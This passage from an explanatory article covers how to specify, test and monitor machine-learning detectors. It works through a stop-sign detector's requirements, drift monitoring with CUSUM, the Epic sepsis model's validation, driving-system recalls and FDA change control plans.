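- It shall detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of the sign.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist shall be below 1% in each frame.
- It shall place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The first requirement needs more precise wording. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds and records about 173 frames at 30 frames per second. If the 95% applies to every sign separately, the detector can miss each sign in at most eight frames. If it applies to all frames together, the detector could miss one in 20 signs entirely and still pass.

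The second stage combines the three requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. It also requires the developer to show that reaching this minimum satisfies all three, which is impossible because a detector can reach it and still fail the first. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90% of frames, with perfect boxes and no false alarms, and cannot find it in the rest at any confidence threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, although it misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

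The score is also a poor check on position because it compares boxes in the image. A box with half the correct area, centred on the sign, has an IoU of 0.5, which testers often accept as a detection. If the car judged distance from the size of that box, it would estimate that a sign 80 metres away was about 113 metres away.

For robustness, the detector has to reach the same score across ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The values listed for these conditions form 1,728 combinations. The developer would have to state whether the score applies to each combination, to each value separately or to the average, which are very different requirements.

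These problems do not count against safety cases in general. AMLAS requires a separate claim that the testable requirements are a valid translation of the original ones, which a reviewer can challenge directly. A reviewer given only a final score of 0.90 would not know what it was supposed to guarantee.

The weakness of a safety case is that someone who already believes a system is safe can write a persuasive one. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. Paterson and colleagues also caution that reusing an argument from another project can be dangerous if the argument does not fit the new one. An independent reviewer should therefore try to disprove the main claims,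 as with the stop-sign score, instead of only checking that every box in the diagram has evidence under it.

### Whether to fix the pass mark

A fixed pass mark prevents a developer from relaxing a requirement after seeing the results. Shahbeigi and colleagues relaxed the accuracy requirement for their lane-detection network. With an external pass mark, they would have had to improve the network or defend an exception. Fixed pass marks also make products easier to compare and give small developers a clear goal.

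But the same figure can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. A 10% miss rate per image may be acceptable if the system combines twelve images and the misses are not clustered, but not if it relies on a single image. The regulator would also have to specify the mix of test conditions, since the network in the earlier airport example met a 10% limit at one airport and exceeded it at the other.

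It is hard to set a single pass mark for medical devices with different uses. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. Its main trial set pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the device achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. DermaSensor's specificity is more than 60 percentage points below that pass mark, but the device helped doctors find more cancers.

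The IDx-DR result also shows why a pass mark needs a rule for treating uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The device passed on its measured sensitivity, but it would have failed if the lower end of the interval had needed to exceed 85%.

Paterson and colleagues argue that a single performance threshold is rarely enough to define safety, and that developers often have to trade one measure against another. This is a good reason to use several limits, but a regulator can still reasonably set common ones where products do the same job and a failure has similar consequences, as with braking for a pedestrian. Where the uses differ, it makes more sense to fix the method by requiring developers to derive the limit from the safety target, choose it before the test and show that a confidence bound meets it.

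For No Entry signs, a regulator could combine the two by fixing the permitted rate of missed signs per encounter, the false-alarm limit and the test conditions. Developers could still choose the camera, the number of images and the per-frame miss rate. A detector that needs twelve mediocre images and one that needs three good ones would then have to pass the same test.

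## Checking performance in service and after model updates

Tests before release cover the conditions that the developer thought of, while aircraft in service encounter the real mix of airports, weather, dirty lenses and worn signs. Fifty aircraft each making five flights a day pass about 500 No Entry signs a day. In 30 days they pass about 15,000, the number that the shortest test of the sign detector requires.

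Those encounters are hard to score because, unlike the images in a test set, they have no labels. An aircraft's log contains only what the component reported, so if the component misses a sign, the log looks the same as if no sign had been there.

False alarms leave much more evidence. *Failing to Learn*, a 2017 paper on self-driving cars, explains that test drivers easily notice when a car stops or swerves for a phantom object. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the regulator about Tesla cars that slowed suddenly with nothing ahead, and 25,731 reports to Tesla, although investigators identified no collisions. The number of complaints is not a false-alarm rate, because complaints to NHTSA tended to coincide with recalls and news stories and so partly reflect publicity.

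### Finding the misses

The best source for checking the sign detector is again a surveyed map of the airport's signs, together with the aircraft's recorded positions. Someone still has to check the video for each apparent miss, because the airport may have moved the sign or a van may have hidden it. If there is no such map, an operator can compare the camera's detections with those of a second sensor, such as radar.

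Software can also use later frames of an object to check earlier ones. If the network detects a sign at 40 metres, the sign was there at 85 metres too, so the software can work backwards through the recording and count the earlier frames in which the network missed it. This takes little effort and measures the per-frame miss rate at long range, but it can't reveal signs that the network missed in every frame.

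A second network can be used to detect the first one's misses. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained one on the internal features of a road-sign detector. When it found 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its reports were correct on two European datasets. The share of correct reports would be lower in service if misses were rarer than in those datasets. Because the second network depends on the detector's features, both networks may miss a sign that hardly affects those features.

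Human reviewers can check a random sample of the material in which the detector reported nothing. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (2014) describes a method in which they continue until they have found a fixed number of objects. If they find 10 objects in 5,000 samples, about 0.2% of the samples contain a miss, and multiplying this rate by the total number of samples available estimates the number of misses. This works well for single frames. For whole signs, a reviewer would have to check about 50,000 encounters to find ten misses if the component were at its limit of 2 misses in 10,000. It makes more sense to review every encounter that another source flags, plus a small random sample of the rest to look for misses that were not flagged.

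Incident reports include the misses that did the most harm, but the reports are few and may omit some of the worst cases. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter about Tesla's crash data that a car sends no automatic report after a crash severe enough to disable its data link.

### Estimating misses from two imperfect detectors

When no source is complete, a developer can compare two incomplete ones. In this invented example, aircraft carry a second detector that finds 95% of signs, and they pass 100,000 signs:

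| | Second detector finds the sign | Second detector misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign detector confirms it | 94,981 | 4,999 |
| Sign detector misses it | 19 | Unknown |

If the two detectors' misses are independent, the ratio between the rows is the same in both columns:

signs missed by both ≈ 4,999 × 19 / 94,981 ≈ 1

The sign detector therefore missed about 20 signs, or 2 in 10,000, which is its limit. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by making two catches and counting the animals that appear in both.

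If there were also 50 encounters with signs so faded that neither detector finds them, all 50 would fall in the unknown cell. The three known counts would not change, so the estimate would still be 20, but the true number would be 70, or 7 in 10,000. The method measures only how often the sign detector misses signs that the second detector can find, so the estimate is too low whenever the two tend to miss the same signs. A second camera of the same type is therefore a poor choice for the second detector, whereas the surveyed map would reveal the faded signs.

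False alarms from the second detector bias the estimate upward. If it also reports 100 signs that don't exist, the developer would count them as misses and estimate about 125 misses instead of 20, so a person should check every sign that only the second detector reports. The estimate also has sampling error. Even if the two detectors are independent, finding 19 misses among 95,000 signs gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9 in 10,000 on the miss rate.

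### Three ways performance can drift

A component can stop meeting its limit even if nobody changes it, because both parts of Pai's failure sum can change: how often each input occurs, P(x), and whether the answer is wrong, e(x).

The distribution of input images, P(x), changes if an airline starts flying to a foggier airport or a mechanic fits a camera with a different colour balance. The network may then receive more of the images it handles badly.

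The target can also become more or less common. If new routes pass six signs per flight instead of two, the miss rate per sign stays the same but the number of missed signs per flight triples. If the target becomes rarer, precision falls, as it did for the invented detector in the first section.

In the third kind of drift, the right answer for a given input changes, so e(x) changes even though the model does not. For example, a better treatment may lower the risk for patients whose records look the same as before, so a model trained on older records overestimates their risk.

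Simple input statistics, such as the brightness and contrast that some runtime monitors use, can reveal the first kind of drift without labels. They can miss the third kind because the inputs may look the same as before. Detecting the third kind requires confirmed answers, which can take months to arrive in medicine. In a paper described in RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the FDA lists changes in clinical practice, patients and data inputs among the causes of drift, and warns that tests on past data do not effectively predict performance in a changing hospital.

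### A monitoring rule and its false alarms

A single bad day may be chance, but a small rise that lasts is probably real. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excess over the normal level. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives this form for an upward shift:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the day's value, μ₀ is the normal mean and k is an allowance, often half a standard deviation. The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h, commonly four standard deviations.

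Suppose the sign detector's per-frame miss rate, which the developer calculates from the surveyed map, is normally 8%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point from day to day. With k at 0.5 points, only the part of each day's rate above 8.5% adds to the sum. Rates of 9.4%, 9.1%, 9.6%, 8.7% and 10.1% on successive days bring S to 0.9, 1.5, 2.6, 2.8 and 4.4, so a threshold of 4 gives an alarm on the fifth day. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, the average times are roughly:

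| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise from 8% to 9% | Time to detect a rise from 8% to 8.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points | 340 days | 8 days | 27 days |
| 6 points | 7 years | 12 days | 51 days |
| 8 points | 52 years | 16 days | 84 days |

The middle row looks like a good compromise, since four more days of delay cut the false alarms to about an eighth. But false alarms would be more common in practice than the table suggests, because a foggy week raises the miss rate on several days in a row. *KAISEN* (2026) tested the same three thresholds, in standard deviations, on clinical risk models with simulated drift. At the middle threshold, the rule detected the drift in 40 of 48 runs, and all 27 false alarms came from five runs. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold and advises hospitals to set an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, then calibrate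 the threshold on their own patients.

Running more checks makes a false alarm more likely. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the results are independent from day to day. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day cycles with five common drift detectors and found that correcting for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss real drift.

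The component misses entire signs too rarely for a daily rate to be useful. At the limit of 2 in 10,000, the fleet of 50 aircraft would miss about three signs a month. If the developer investigates every month with eight or more misses, a component at the limit triggers a false alarm about once in seven years. If its miss rate triples, the developer has a 68% chance of detecting this in the first month, after about nine missed signs. The per-frame rate gives earlier warning of many problems, but it would barely change if the network always missed a few particular signs, so the developer needs both rules.

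CUSUM can also track the sensitivity of a medical detector. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) did this in simulations, with few false alarms and short delays. The delays would be longer in a hospital, because it often learns of a missed cancer only at a later examination.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The records ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis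 Model in Question* (2021).

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in earlier research the sensitivity was 33% and the precision was 12%. For the 38,455 hospitalizations, these figures mean that the model missed about 1,800 of 2,700 sepsis cases and that about 6,500 of its 7,400 alerts were false.

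Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over which cases counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

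Later studies mostly supported the 2021 result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 patients, with very large differences between hospitals. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The second version triggered the alerts, while the first ran on the same patients without triggering any.

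| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision when the model finds 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but the score at which it found 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 (out of 100). A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get a very different miss rate. The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as misses reduces the share found from 60% to about 42%.

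Even this study could not detect every miss. It counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it has no record of patients whose sepsis both the doctors and the model overlooked. The faded signs posed the same problem. Alerts can also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

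As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

### Driving systems under investigation and recall

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must supervise it. A separate runtime monitor is meant to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view. NHTSA began investigating this monitor in October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a more detailed stage of the investigation, which began in March 2026 and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

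NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it had reviewed, the monitor did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions.

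Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars cannot be used as a failure rate, because the count leaves out every occasion on which FSD lost sight of a car and the driver braked in time. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. In July 2026, NHTSA used *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to ask for the mileage driven with FSD, detection distances in fog, smoke and glare, and the time from the first appearance of an obstruction to the driver's alert. These figures are needed to calculate the failure rate and the warning time.

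Waymo's driverless cars had a different problem, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) sets out. The main dates in 2026 were:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix fail to recognise ramp closure signs and enter planned freeway construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
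| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software |

The report gives two possible causes for the May events, a failure to recognise the construction zone and too much priority on avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a detection error, so a better detector alone might not have been enough. The dates also show that failures in a fleet can cluster in time, which a monthly average would hide. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day and all seven Bay Area events on another, which is plausible when every car runs the same software and meets similar closures.

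For the same reason, one event can justify a recall. In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke. Zoox found no other such event but recalled all 105 vehicles with the software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Both companies estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

### Comparing the old and new versions

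The usual remedy is an update, after which the old test results no longer apply, because retraining can change any of the network's answers. The developer has to test again, and the most informative test runs both versions on the same cases. These invented results are for 10,000 images containing a sign:

| Condition | Images | Old version misses | New version misses | Newly missed | Newly found |
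| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 7,000 | 350 | 230 | 40 | 160 |
| Rain | 2,000 | 250 | 230 | 50 | 70 |
| Low sun | 1,000 | 200 | 340 | 160 | 20 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **800** | **800** | **250** | **250** |

Both versions miss 8% of the images, but in low sun the new one misses 34% instead of 20%. Engineers call such new failures regressions. The developer could also have found this one by calculating a separate miss rate for each condition, but only if they had thought to include low sun as a condition. Comparing the two versions image by image produces a list of the 250 images that only the new version misses, so a reviewer can look for what they have in common.

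Testing both versions on the same images also lets the developer detect smaller changes. Suppose the old version misses 100 of 1,000 independent images and the new one misses 112. If each version was tested on a separate set, chance alone would produce an increase at least this large about 20% of the time. If both were tested on the same set, the new version might miss 15 images that the old one found and find three that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 18 changes would be as likely to be a new detection as a new miss, and 15 or more would be new misses only 0.4% of the time. When the images come from video, the developer should count encounters instead of images.

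An aircraft can also run the new version silently while the old one continues to alert the crew, as the hospitals did with the first sepsis model. The 50 aircraft would collect 15,000 paired encounters in a month. The developer should review every disagreement, but needs the map or another source to identify signs that both versions miss. The developer can then update separate estimates for each kind of weather, as the CUBICS method does.

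Past failures belong in a permanent regression set that every new version has to pass. Measuring a new version's overall miss rate requires fresh encounters, because the regression set consists of selected cases that the developer has probably trained on. It is better to limit the miss rate in each important condition and have somebody review the new failures than to forbid any newly missed image, since that rule would block nearly every useful update.

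A large average improvement doesn't remove the need to check performance in specific conditions. In November 2026, Tesla said that FSD version 15 had improved its "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company had not defined a critical intervention or given a baseline. Even if the figure is right, it does not show whether the new version is better in glare. In July, NHTSA had asked Tesla how it defines "regressions" and what comparisons between versions it has.

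### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

A regulator that reviewed every retrained model from the beginning would slow down repairs as well as careless changes. For medical devices, US law has offered another route since December 2022, the predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

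- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the stated changes without another submission if it follows the stated methods. The plan can cover both manual and automatic updates. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new submission.

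The FDA also says that test data should generally come from different sites than the training and tuning data. A manufacturer can seek clearance for a new device on the grounds that it is equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer must then compare the new device with the existing one as it was before any changes under the plan, so that small changes don't accumulate unnoticed.

Few manufacturers so far use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified.

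A similar plan for the sign detector might let the developer retrain it on new images of fog, but not change the camera, the confirmation rule or the ODD. Each new version would have to meet the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 on fresh encounters, stay within a miss limit for each kind of weather, and pass the regression set. If a new version failed any of these checks, the aircraft would keep the old one. The plan would not cover using the detector to apply the brakes.

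The plan should also limit the number of attempts, since every further test gives an unacceptable version another chance to pass by luck.
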